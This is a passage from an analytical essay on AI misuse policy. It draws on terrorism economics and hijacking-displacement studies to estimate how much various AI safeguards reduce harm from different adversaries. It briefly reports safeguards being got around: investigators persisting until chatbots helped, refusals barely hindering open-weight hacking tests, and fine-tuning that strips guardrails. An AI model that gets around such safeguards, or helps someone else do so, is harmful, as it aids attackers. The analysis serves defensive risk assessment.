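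The first major attack could also be conventional. If Boko Haram used AI to improve a bomb that killed 60 people, the attack would exceed Casper's casualty threshold without involving a pathogen, chemical weapon or malware. But investigators might struggle to show that AI made the bomb deadlier, so people could disagree about whether the attack was "AI-enabled". An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional threats about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

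How much anyone learns about an attacker's goal may depend on the model he used. The developer of a closed model might have records showing which targets the attacker considered, what he rejected and whether he ever hesitated. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer and destroyed the computer before the attack, investigators might have to infer his goal from the damage he caused.

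## What attackers do when one method is blocked

The damage from an attack may show what the attacker wanted, but not which other methods he rejected because defenses had made them too difficult. AI companies rarely learn this either, because they can't see what a user does elsewhere after a refusal. Some of the best evidence about what attackers do next comes from airports. In 1973 the United States suddenly made hijacking much harder, and researchers could compare the numbers of hijackings and other attacks before and after the change.

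### Spreading a budget over several methods

Becker's model of crime describes how someone decides whether an attack is worth making. Economists who study terrorism also ask how a group divides its resources between kinds of attack. Bocchino, in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, quotes the economist Walter Enders as saying that terrorist groups economize on scarce resources much as businesses do. If one kind of attack starts to require more resources, they do more of the similar kinds.

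Suppose a group can hijack planes or kidnap people. It carries out x₁ hijackings at a price of p₁ each and x₂ kidnappings at a price of p₂ each, and its total resources are R. The group's problem is to

maximize U(x₁, x₂) subject to p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ ≤ R

U is the value the group places on a mix of attacks. The price of an attack includes time, people and the risk of capture as well as money. If the group uses both methods and can adjust the mix freely, the last dollar spent on hijacking adds as much value as the last dollar spent on kidnapping. Metal detectors raise p₁, so a dollar spent on hijacking now buys less, and the group may do better by spending it on kidnapping.

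How much the group switches depends on U. In the table, the group has $120,000 and each attack initially costs $10,000, so it carries out six hijackings and six kidnappings. The middle column shows what it does if the price of a hijacking rises to $30,000. The last column shows what it does if both prices stay at $10,000 but it loses a third of its budget.

| Value of a mix (U) | Hijacking costs three times as much | Budget falls by a third |
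|---|---|---|
| √x₁ + √x₂ | 1 hijacking, 9 kidnappings | 4 of each |
| log x₁ + log x₂ | 2 hijackings, 6 kidnappings | 4 of each |
| The smaller of x₁ and x₂ | 3 of each | 4 of each |

In the first row, the two methods are substitutes, so making one more expensive leads the group to use the other more. In the middle row, the group keeps spending $60,000 on each method, so hijackings fall and kidnappings don't change. In the third row, the methods are complements. Each is useless without the other, so protecting planes also prevents three kidnappings. So the model doesn't imply that blocking one method always pushes attackers toward another.

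Real groups sometimes treat different kinds of violence as complements. *A transformation of political violence?* (Gleditsch, Polo and Ruggeri, 2026) gives the example of the Tamil Tigers, who fought a conventional war in northern Sri Lanka while carrying out suicide bombings in the capital. The bombings forced the government to divert effort from the northern front. Better protection for the capital might therefore have weakened the Tigers' army too.

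### Raising a price or cutting the budget

The first row of the table also shows why it matters whether a government makes one method take more resources or cuts the group's total resources. The group values one hijacking and nine kidnappings exactly as much as four of each, so the two policies hurt it equally. But the public suffers ten attacks under the first policy and eight under the second.

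Enders concludes that governments should concentrate on terrorists' money, weapons and recruits, because this reduces every kind of attack. *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019) similarly argues that governments rely too much on defenses that deflect attacks and too little on weakening the groups themselves. Yet it also reports that after governments restricted terrorist financing in 2001, groups soon found other sources of money, such as kidnapping ransoms.

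If a chatbot helps a group of attackers with only one method, that method becomes cheaper and the group shifts effort toward it. If the chatbot halves the price of every method, the group can afford twice as many attacks of every kind, as if its budget had doubled. An evaluator who tested the chatbot's help with only one method would miss most of that increase.

The model assumes that the group spends all its money on attacks. A more realistic version would allow for exit by letting the group keep some of the money or spend it on peaceful activities. In that version, whether attackers exit or switch methods when the price of one method rises is an empirical question.

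### US hijackings before and after 1973

Hijackers targeted US airliners 124 times between 1968 and 1972. From January 5, 1973, airlines had to search all passengers and their carry-on bags electronically for weapons. Only one hijacking took place that year, and ten more took place over the next three years.

Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, used Becker's approach to estimate how many hijackings the new measures had prevented. He measured how the quarterly number of hijackings varied with the chance of capture, the chance of prison after capture and the length of sentences. He then used the pattern up to 1972 to forecast the number of hijackings without compulsory screening, assuming the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level. He concluded that there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 than the eleven that occurred.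 The detailed estimates in the article run only from 41 to 60, so 67 may be a little high.

Hijacking might also have been a fad that was ending anyway. Landes tested this by using the number of hijackings in other countries to measure the fad's strength. Halving foreign hijackings between 1968 and 1972 would have been associated with 19 to 23 fewer in the United States. Raising the chance of capture from its average of 45% to 80% would have prevented 68 to 78. The chance of capture in the United States also didn't predict hijackings abroad, though it probably would have if both had merely followed the same fad.

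Many of these hijackers were not terrorists. In 1969, 96% of them wanted to go to Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution. By 1972 the share had fallen to 25%, partly because returning hijackers had revealed how Cuba treated them. In the economic model, Cuba's reduced appeal lowered the value of hijacking rather than raising its price.

Other hijackers wanted money. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000, and nobody ever found him. Seventeen imitators demanded an average of more than $300,000 each, and all of them failed. A new imitator who put his chance of success at 1 in 18 could have expected to gain about $17,000 on average, while those who went to prison were sentenced to an average of 43 years. A change to the planes' rear doors also made jumping more dangerous. These attempts stopped by the end of 1972, just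 before compulsory screening began, so metal detectors can't have been the cause.

Landes also reported that authorities sent 15 of 60 captured hijackers to mental institutions before 1973 and 2 of 12 afterwards. If security had discouraged only people who calculate carefully, the share sent to institutions should have risen. The later sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that mentally ill hijackers ignored the new risks.

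However, Landes counted only hijackings, so his forecast can't show whether the people deterred by screening did something else instead. He estimated that screening cost between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking it deterred. If half of the people deterred had committed an equally serious crime instead, the cost of each crime prevented would have been twice as high.

### Fewer hijackings, more kidnappings

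Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analyzed several kinds of attack together, using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. An attack is transnational if it involves more than one country, such as when the attackers and victims have different nationalities. The study used a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which the number of attacks of each kind depends on recent numbers of every kind. Adding a variable for when a policy began shows whether each kind of attack became more or less common than its past pattern would predict.

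After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell. Kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions," in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, increased. Hijacking and kidnapping therefore look like substitutes, which makes sense because both provide hostages to bargain with. Incidents involving diplomats fell along with hijackings, as complements would.

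Enders describes the result as a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complex operations such as kidnappings. A pooled estimate from several studies is consistent with this. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven with moderately rigorous evaluations. Five of these covered airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, they showed that tighter security on average reduced hijackings by about 6.25 per unit of time and increased other attacks by about 6.8. The effect on all attacks combined was not statistically significant.

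Airport security may still have reduced attacks overall, but by too little for the studies to detect. The five studies also aren't five independent confirmations, because four of them used data from 1968 to 1988 and probably counted many of the same attacks.

The number of attacks is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose security prevents six hijackings that would have killed three people in total, but leads to six more assassinations that kill one person each. The number of attacks stays the same, but deaths rise by three. Todd Sandler argued in a lecture, described in NSF's *Game Theorist Describes Unintended Consequences of U.S. Counterterrorism Policies*, that attackers who turned from protected buildings to unprotected people caused more human suffering.

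When a country fortifies its embassies, attackers can change their method or target another country's diplomats. Enders and Sandler found that fortifying US embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations, as terrorists attacked officials outside the compounds. An earlier article, *Assessing the impact of terrorist‐thwarting policies*, found that the extra US security also put other countries' diplomats at somewhat greater risk.

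The evidence for protecting embassies is weaker than the evidence for protecting airports. The few rigorous evaluations contain 28 estimates of how protecting embassies and diplomats affected terrorism. Three show a decrease, six show an increase and 19 show no statistically detectable change. Airports may be easier to protect because every passenger has to pass through a checkpoint, whereas diplomats have to leave the embassy.

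### Terrorists and other hijackers

In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) asked whether security measures affected terrorists differently from other hijackers. They collected data on 1,101 attempted hijackings around the world between 1931 and 2003, using records from the US Federal Aviation Administration, RAND and their own terrorism database. Detailed information was available only up to 1985, so the statistical analysis covered 826 attempts.

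The study classified a hijacking as terrorist if the hijackers made political, economic, religious or social demands. It also recorded whether they wanted money or a flight to Cuba. About half of the cases fit none of these categories. In some of them, the hijackers were seeking asylum, robbing passengers or suffering from mental illness. A few other cases fit more than one. In November 1972, for instance, the hijackers of a Southern Airways jet made political demands, asked for $2 million and flew to Cuba.

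Governments introduced six major security measures in just over two years, so the study couldn't separate all their effects. It tested for effects at three dates: October 1970, when Cuba made hijacking a crime; January 1972, when the FAA ordered tighter screening; and February 1973. By the last date, US airports had installed metal detectors and stationed police at checkpoints, and the United States and Cuba had agreed to return or prosecute hijackers.

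The study used a hazard model, which estimates how soon an event will happen. Here the event is the next hijacking attempt, Y days after the current one:

h(Y) = λ₀(Y) × exp(β₁ × policies + β₂ × purpose + β₃ × context)

The hazard, h, is the rate at which the next attempt occurs, given that it hasn't happened yet. λ₀ is the baseline rate, and the context includes the year, the place of departure and the success of recent hijackings. A negative coefficient for a policy means the next attempt tends to come later. For example, a coefficient of −0.996 multiplies the rate by exp(−0.996), or about 0.37, which is a 63% reduction. The table converts the coefficients for the 1973 measures this way.

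| Hijackings | Attempts | Coefficient | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −0.949 | −61% |
| From US airports | 265 | −1.598 | −80% |
| From other countries | 556 | −0.653 | −48% |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | −0.967 | −62% |
| Nonterrorist | 700 | −0.996 | −63% |
| Terrorist | 123 | −0.644 | −47%, not significant |

Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures reduced nonterrorist hijackings but not terrorist ones. This fits their expectation that a person willing to die for a cause will care less about arrest. They add that a group may value publicity or status more than the safety of its members.

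But the estimated effect on terrorists is large and barely missed statistical significance. The coefficient is 1.57 times its standard error, and the study's test required about 1.64. With only 123 cases, the data are compatible with anything from a 76% fall in terrorist hijackings to a 17% rise. The study also reports that the difference between the terrorist and nonterrorist coefficients is not significant (z = 0.78). The evidence that terrorists responded less than other hijackers is therefore weak, and it doesn't show that they didn't respond at all.

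Another result is a reason for caution about all the estimates. The 1972 screening order applied only to US airports, yet hijackings fell in other countries and not in the United States. Foreign hijackers may have misunderstood the order, or foreign airports may have copied it, but something unrelated may instead have changed at about the same time. An unrelated change could also have affected the 1973 results.

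The fall in attempts also doesn't mean that everyone gave up. The FAA counted a hijacking only if the person got past the airport's security gates, so a man whom guards caught with a gun before that point would not appear in the data. The difference between being caught and giving up matters a lot for an adversary model, because someone who was only unlucky at the checkpoint may try again.

### What counts as a successful hijacking

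The FAA counted a hijacking as successful if the hijackers took control of the plane, reached their destination and avoided immediate arrest or death on landing. After the 1973 measures, the estimated chance of success fell from 30% to 5% for flights from US airports and from 90% to 43% for flights diverted to Cuba. The measures had no significant effect on the success of terrorist hijackings.

This definition suits someone who wants to reach Cuba or keep a ransom. It works badly for a group that wants publicity, which the group may get even if police arrest every hijacker on the runway. Dugan and colleagues point out that the FAA's definition would classify the September 11, 2001, attacks as failures because the hijackers died and never landed. Those attacks fall outside the period of the statistical analysis, but they show that a measure of success can be badly misleading when it is based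 on the wrong goal.

The definition also affects what researchers can learn about imitation. According to Dugan and colleagues, Robert Holden studied US hijackings from 1968 to 1972 and found that successful ones led to further attempts of the same type. Each successful hijacking for transportation led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, with a median delay of 60 days. Each successful hijacking for extortion led to two more, with a median delay of 44 days. Holden found no such effect for failed attempts or between the two types.

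If Holden is right, security that makes hijackings fail can prevent many more attempts than it stops directly. Suppose each success inspires two new attempts and 30% of attempts succeed. Each attempt then leads to 0.6 more on average, each of those leads to another 0.6, and so on, for a total of 2.5 attempts including the first. If better security cuts the success rate to 10%, the total falls by half to 1.25, even if the risk of arrest deters nobody.

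Dugan and colleagues also found that hijackings became more frequent after a cluster of successes, but only among nonterrorists. Terrorists may not copy one another in this way, or they may copy hijackings that attract attention, which can count as failures under the FAA's definition.

### When attacks don't move elsewhere

Criminologists call it "displacement" when blocked offenders switch to another target, method, place or time. Research on situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce the opportunities for crime, has repeatedly found that displacement is not inevitable, although many people assume it is, especially in terrorism. Whether it happens depends largely on the crime and on how easily the offender can find a substitute.

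Protecting some targets can even reduce crime against unprotected ones, which criminologists call a "diffusion of benefits." One possible reason is that offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends. For instance, if a town installs cameras in half of its parking lots, a thief who can't tell which half may avoid them all. Blocking one method could also reduce the use of a complementary one, since an attacker who gives up the first may have less use for the second. The fall in diplomatic incidents after airports installed metal detectors could be a diffusion of benefits.

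To judge a security measure fairly, researchers have to count the attacks it prevents, the attacks it displaces to other methods, and the attacks it deters on targets it doesn't cover. Suppose airport security prevents ten hijackings, four of those hijackers turn to kidnapping, and attackers cancel two planned attacks on airline offices because they assume security has improved there too. The net reduction is 10 − 4 + 2, or eight attacks. Researchers would miss part of this result if they looked only at kidnappings, which rose through displacement, or only at airline offices, where protection spread.

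Analysis of terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed metal detectors shows that some of their other methods, targets and weapons became more common afterwards and others less common. The economic model would predict this mixture for a group whose methods include both substitutes and complements.

Gleditsch and colleagues also found little sign of strict substitution between terrorism and civil war. Rebels increasingly used terrorist attacks within civil wars, whereas terrorism should have grown mainly outside them if it had been replacing conventional fighting. This evidence covers long-term trends and doesn't show how groups respond when a government blocks a particular method.

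### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from studying different people. The table compares the three main hijacking studies.

| Study | Attacks counted | Period analyzed | Attackers | Could detect a switch to other attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landes | Hijackings of US airliners | 1961–1976 | Mostly people seeking transportation or ransom | No |
| Enders and Sandler | Several kinds of transnational terrorism | 1968–1988 | Terrorists | Yes |
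| Dugan and colleagues | Hijackings worldwide | 1947–1985 | Terrorists and others | No |

Dugan and colleagues identified only five terrorist hijackings that began in the United States, out of more than 260. The collapse in US hijackings therefore can't have been mainly terrorists turning to kidnapping, so Enders's claim of a one-for-one switch need not contradict Landes's conclusion that security prevented dozens of hijackings.

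Suppose 100 people each plan to hijack a plane, 80 to get a free trip to Cuba and 20 as members of terrorist groups. Airport security stops them all. The 80 stay at home, and the 20 each carry out a kidnapping instead. A study of hijackings finds 100 fewer, and a study of terrorism finds 20 fewer hijackings and 20 more kidnappings. Both findings are correct, because most of the would-be hijackers gave up and all of the terrorists switched to kidnapping.

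The period a study covers also matters. US hijackings fell to two in 1973 by the count of Dugan and colleagues, which includes private planes, but rose again to 20 in 1980 and 21 in 1983. A study that stopped in 1976 would have missed the rise. Llussá and Tavares (2007), in *The economics of terrorism*, conclude from earlier research that terrorists shift attacks to other times as well as to other methods and targets. A quiet year could therefore mean that a group has given up or that it is saving its resources for later.

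Over a longer period, more unrelated events can affect the results. Jenkins (2023), in *The Terrorist Threat to Transportation Targets and Preventive Measures*, reports that terrorist hijackings had almost disappeared by 2020, while attacks on trains, buses and other public surface transportation had increased into the 2010s. Better airport security may have contributed to that increase. But the groups, their goals and the wars they were fighting had also changed since 1973, so attacks on trains could have increased even without airport metal detectors.

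Researchers also have to decide which other attacks to count. If they count too few, they may miss the method that attackers switched to, but if they count many, some will probably increase by chance. With ten unrelated kinds of attack and a 5% chance of a false increase in each, the chance of finding at least one false increase is about 40%. News-based data also miss any displacement to attacks that no newspaper reports.

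None of these studies observed an attacker deciding what to do after security blocked a hijacking. They inferred the decision from attack totals, so even if kidnappings rose by exactly as many as hijackings fell, some groups could have given up hijacking while different groups took up kidnapping.

An attacker's goal helps predict which of these responses is likely, because another method is a substitute only if it can achieve the same goal. Kidnapping an ambassador could win publicity or the release of prisoners, but it would not get a fugitive to Havana. A man who wanted $200,000 could have robbed a bank instead, but the robbery would not have appeared in the data of any of the three studies.

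## How the assumed adversary changes the value of each safeguard

An attacker's goal affects what he does after a safeguard blocks him, and therefore how much the safeguard is worth. The same filter can be nearly useless against a political group that has other weapons, but very valuable against someone who wants to cause mass death and has no other way to do it.

### The exit, switch, persist calculation

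The harm that remains after a developer adds a safeguard is

residual harm per attempt = (share who switch × expected harm by the other route) + (share who persist × expected harm by the blocked route)

Expected harm is the chance of success multiplied by the damage, and people who exit add none. An expected harm of 100 units could represent a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that does a million units of damage.

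The table applies the formula to one safeguard, a filter that blocks most requests for help with an attack. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Adversary | Harm before | Exit / switch / persist | Harm by switching | Harm by persisting | Residual harm | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking | 0.1 | 20% / 70% / 10% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.068 | 32% |
| Strategic-political | 6 | 5% / 75% / 20% | 5.6 | 4 | 5 | 17% |
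| Expressive | 1 | 50% / 40% / 10% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 65% |
| Nihilistic | 100 | 10% / 60% / 30% | 5 | 20 | 9 | 91% |

For the profit-seeker, the residual harm is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.068. Most fraudsters move to another chatbot that works almost as well. The political group rarely gives up and has other methods that do 93% as much harm. Half of the expressive adversaries lose interest, which accounts for most of the benefit in that row.

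The nihilistic adversary gives up only 10% of the time, but the filter prevents 91% of the harm. Of the 91 units prevented, 57 come from people who switch, because their next-best method does 5 units of harm instead of 100. Switching defeats a safeguard only when the alternative is nearly as harmful. Another 24 units come from people who persist with less success, and 10 come from people who give up.

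That condition can change suddenly. If someone releases an open-weight model that offers the nihilistic adversary a route worth 90, the residual harm becomes 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 20, or 60, and the same filter prevents only 40% of the harm. Even 40% is probably too high, since some of the people who would have persisted will prefer the easier route. If 25 of every 30 do, the filter prevents less than a quarter of the harm.

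A developer can easily miss this because it sees only its own users, so a user who switches to another model looks the same as one who gives up. In the profit-seeking row, the harm done with the developer's own model falls from 0.1 to 0.005, or 95%, while the harm to the public falls by 32%. Red teams could correct for this by giving the same task to the best available alternatives, including open-weight models, and reporting both results.

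The percentages also don't measure the total harm the filter prevents. Blocking one nihilistic attempt prevents as much harm as blocking over 2,800 attempts at fraud. But there are far more than 2,800 fraud attempts for every nihilistic one, so the argument about rare adversaries doesn't settle which type of adversary matters most.

### A harm equation with a release multiplier

Developers' safety policies set thresholds in such different terms that outsiders can't easily compare them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to translate them into a common unit, expected harm per year. For each kind of attack j,

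E[Hⱼ] = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that one succeeds and h is the harm from each success. AI's contribution is the harm with AI minus the harm without it, added up over all kinds of attack. They then multiply this by a number, s, that depends on how the developer releases the model:

harm under release condition r = sᵣ × harm under public access

For example, the estimate assumes 80 million phishing attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost the victim $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. It also assumes that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 20% more attempts, and that 12% of those extra attempts would succeed, adding $19.2 billion. Across ten kinds of attack, the model would add $67.9 billion a year to a baseline of $500 billion without AI if anyone could use it through the developer's service.

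| Release condition | Multiplier, from least to most skilled attackers | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 for everyone | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 for everyone | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 to 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the estimated added harm below $1 billion a year. California's definition of catastrophic risk also uses a $1 billion figure, but the comparison is loose because the law applies it to a single incident.

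Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the multipliers are their own assumptions and that nobody has measured them. Some of the multipliers look doubtful. For example, they assume that safety filters reduce exposure more for states than for amateurs, although states have the most time and money to get around a filter. More plausibly, they assume that only 1% of the least skilled attackers would get through customer vetting, but that nearly all of the most skilled would, since they can pose as legitimate customers.

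The multipliers depend on the attacker's skill, not the attacker's goal. But phishing, invoice fraud and common malware account for about 73% of the $67.9 billion estimate, so a release test based on it mostly covers crime committed for money. The two most skilled tiers contribute only about $0.25 billion because of the model's assumption that AI-assisted attempts at the hardest attacks will almost always fail. There was too little evidence to make any estimate for biological attacks.

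The equation also has no term for attackers who switch to another model. A multiplier of 0.001 implies that vetting removes 99.9% of the harm that low-skilled attackers do with this model. But if 70% of the people it excludes do 90% as much harm with another model, the total harm from low-skilled attackers falls by only 37%.

The proposed threshold avoids most of these problems because it doesn't depend on the dollar estimates. Any model that can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, within a fixed computing budget, would trigger extra safeguards. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while the earlier models tested never did. OpenAI introduced new restrictions for GPT-5.5 under its safety policy. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so Mythos Preview's higher completion rate triggered no extra safeguards under that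 policy.

### Eight safeguards, four adversaries

The table rates how much each safeguard would reduce harm from each type of adversary. The ratings are judgments based on the adversary models and the evidence discussed below, and they assume that no open-weight model offers the same help.

| Safeguard | Profit-seeking | Strategic-political | Expressive | Nihilistic | Main cost to legitimate users |
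|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Low | Low | High | Low | Harmless questions go unanswered |
| Classifiers | Medium | Medium | High | High | Blocked research and security work |
| Price and rate limits | High | Low | Low | Low | Higher bills and delays for heavy users |
| Identity checks | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Less privacy; no access without documents |
| Account bans | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Lost work after a mistaken ban |
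| Reports to police | Low | Medium | High | High | Police attention to innocent people |
| Restricted access | High | Medium | Low | High | Most people wait for the best models |
| Withheld weights | Medium | High | Low | High | No private or customized copies |

#### Refusals and classifiers

An article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center argues that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and that within this limit the critical variable is what the model agrees to do. This is most plausible for people who give up when a model refuses. The GAO's investigators kept trying, and they eventually got help from all four chatbots. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, also refused some hacking tasks when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested it, but the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the refusals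 barely hindered the tests.

Refusals also do little to stop fraud, because a single message from a fake romantic partner may look like any other affectionate message. To detect the fraud, the model would need access to the other 10,000 messages in the scam.

A classifier is a separate program that checks a model's inputs and outputs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical set of safeguards in which one classifier screens every request, a second reviews the request and the answer together, and both keep a record of what they block. The record is useful against a patient adversary because a series of requests can reveal a plan that no single request does.

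The main difficulty is that attackers are rare. If 100 out of 10 million conversations involve a plot to kill many people, a classifier that catches 95% of the plots and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else will flag 95 plots and about 10,000 innocent conversations. Blocking 10,000 innocent answers to stop 95 plots is tolerable, though less so for a virologist who gets blocked every day. Banning or reporting 10,000 innocent people is much harder to justify, so developers need stronger evidence before taking those steps.

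#### Price and rate limits

A full run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. That cost is negligible for a state and affordable for almost any political group, but it matters to someone who needs thousands of attempts to make a profit. The same run cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but it may be good enough for a criminal with a simpler task. Raising the price of a closed model could therefore lead that criminal to switch to a cheaper one without reducing the harm much.

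For more ambitious attacks, cost can still exclude some people. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could produce working browser exploits for roughly $1,000 each. A gang that expects a $100,000 ransom would readily pay that, but a teenager with a grudge probably couldn't afford it.

The value of a rate limit depends even more on the adversary's goal. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, experts judge that a novice trying to cause a large-scale disaster gains nothing from more than three successful requests a day, because the rest of the work takes so long. The Chinese dating-app studio in Anthropic's threat report had Claude write about 170,000 messages a day. A limit of 1,000 a day would ruin the studio's business but wouldn't slow the novice. It would also stop an honest company from answering 170,000 customer emails a day, so developers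 have to make exceptions, which fraudsters can also apply for.

#### Identity checks, bans and reports to police

A ban works only if opening another account is hard, so its value depends on identity checks. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring both safeguards in units of time. During the main test, the developer tells the red team when it would have banned an account and adds time to their score instead of banning it. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use.

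If a replacement account takes five days to get and the developer bans each account after ten harmful requests, a plan that needs 100 requests requires nine replacements, or 45 extra days. An impulsive person will have given up by then. Someone prepared to spend six months will continue, and so will a scam operation that buys accounts in bulk, as long as the accounts cost less than they earn. State-backed groups can use front companies, stolen accounts or insiders. Identity checks most reliably exclude people who have no documents or are afraid to show them, including dissidents and others with good reason to be afraid.

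Unlike the other safeguards, reports to police can stop a person from using any route at all, so they remain valuable when switching is easy. For example, the nihilistic adversary with an open-weight route worth 90 leaves 60 units of residual harm. If reports led police to stop a third of such people, residual harm would fall to 40, even though the open-weight model would still be available.

Police also need time to act. The Palm Springs bomber researched explosives on an AI chat app almost four months before his attack, which would have been enough time, although the public records don't establish that his questions were alarming enough to justify a report. Reports are less useful against a fraudster in a country whose police won't cooperate. If users learn that a company reports people, the most careful of them will move to models that nobody monitors. A person frightened by his own violent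 thoughts may also stop telling the chatbot about them, which could be a serious loss if it would have talked him out of acting on them.

#### Restricted access and withheld weights

OpenAI launched a program for vetted users after GPT-5.5's test results in April 2026. Such programs can exclude most criminals and lone would-be mass killers, who would struggle to pass as security researchers. They do little to stop an expressive adversary who already owns a gun and wants help with a manifesto, because he doesn't need the most capable model. Restricting access also greatly burdens legitimate users. Small companies and hospitals need to find the flaws in their software too, and they may wait months for a tool that large companies already have.

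Withholding the weights protects the other safeguards, most of which work only while the developer runs the model. Even refusals are fragile after a release. AISI points out that people with the weights can often easily reverse the training behind them. But open weights let a hospital keep patient data on its own computers, let researchers study a model's internals, and give a business a tool that no supplier can change or discontinue. A developer that withholds the weights to stop a small number of people denies these benefits to all of them.

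### Marginal risk

The nihilistic row fell from 91% to 40% because of another developer's action. Developers discuss this problem as marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what other tools already allow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. It recommends the most thorough testing for releases that exceed the best closed models and lighter measures for those well below them. It also notes that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with the tools already available.

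Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how capable an attacker with the weights could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the method, which the company calls malicious fine-tuning. Researchers gave the model further training to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI reports that even this version performed worse than o3, one of its closed models. It concluded that the release added little risk, partly because other open-weight models were already about as capable.

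The same results look less reassuring in absolute terms. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The study warns that a series of releases could raise the danger to a high level even if each adds little. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5%, the total risk rises by 63%, even though every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk.

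The study measured marginal risk only by test scores, but it acknowledges that other differences between models, such as how easy they are to alter and run, could also matter. How much they matter depends on the adversary. A state-backed scientist can already use every open-weight model, so a new chatbot might raise his chance of success only from 9% to 10%. For a teenager who would never set up a model himself and has only the apps on his phone, the same chatbot might raise it from 1% to 10%, a marginal risk nine times as large. An evaluator who compares the chatbot only with the best open-weight model assumes that every adversary can use that model as well as the scientist can.

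### Do one developer's safeguards matter?

Open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reached a similar figure for its successor, GLM-5.3. The gap in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on December 3.

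When models improve quickly, open-weight models can be only slightly behind closed ones in time but still much less capable. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that the methods companies such as Anthropic use to constrain their closed models offer little or no defense once comparable open-weight models exist, because users can remove any guardrails from the open-weight ones.

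Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, questions the danger itself. He had written that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April 2026, the world would have been "more or less fine." He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of much change. A wave of serious software vulnerabilities followed in October. He largely stands by his view, but he admits he is nervous about it and now doubts that "fine" was the right word. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, which is a good reason to expect beginners to do less damage than test scores suggest.

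A quiet month is weak evidence, though. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far doesn't show that open-weight models are safe. Lambert's evidence is strongest against the prediction that criminals would immediately cause chaos, because criminals have the most reason to use a profitable tool at once.

Even if every capability eventually becomes public, the delay gives defenders time to fix flaws. Suppose a new model could exploit 1,000 flaws, and defenders with early access fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month. If attackers get an equally capable open-weight model after six months, 377 flaws remain, compared with 614 if they get it after three months.

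Some defenders can use that time better than others. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement between Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI. Delangue argues that openness helps defenders, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. They may both be right, because Hugging Face employs many people who can run an AI model during an emergency and most hospitals employ nobody who can.

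Delay also affects the four types of adversary differently. A scammer loses several months of income. A political group that wants to disrupt an election may miss it. An impulsive person may never come back. But a quarter of the attackers in Zhang's US terrorism cases planned for longer than most of the measured gaps. An equally patient adversary who wants mass destruction can wait for the open-weight version, unless defenders have used the time to make that version less useful.

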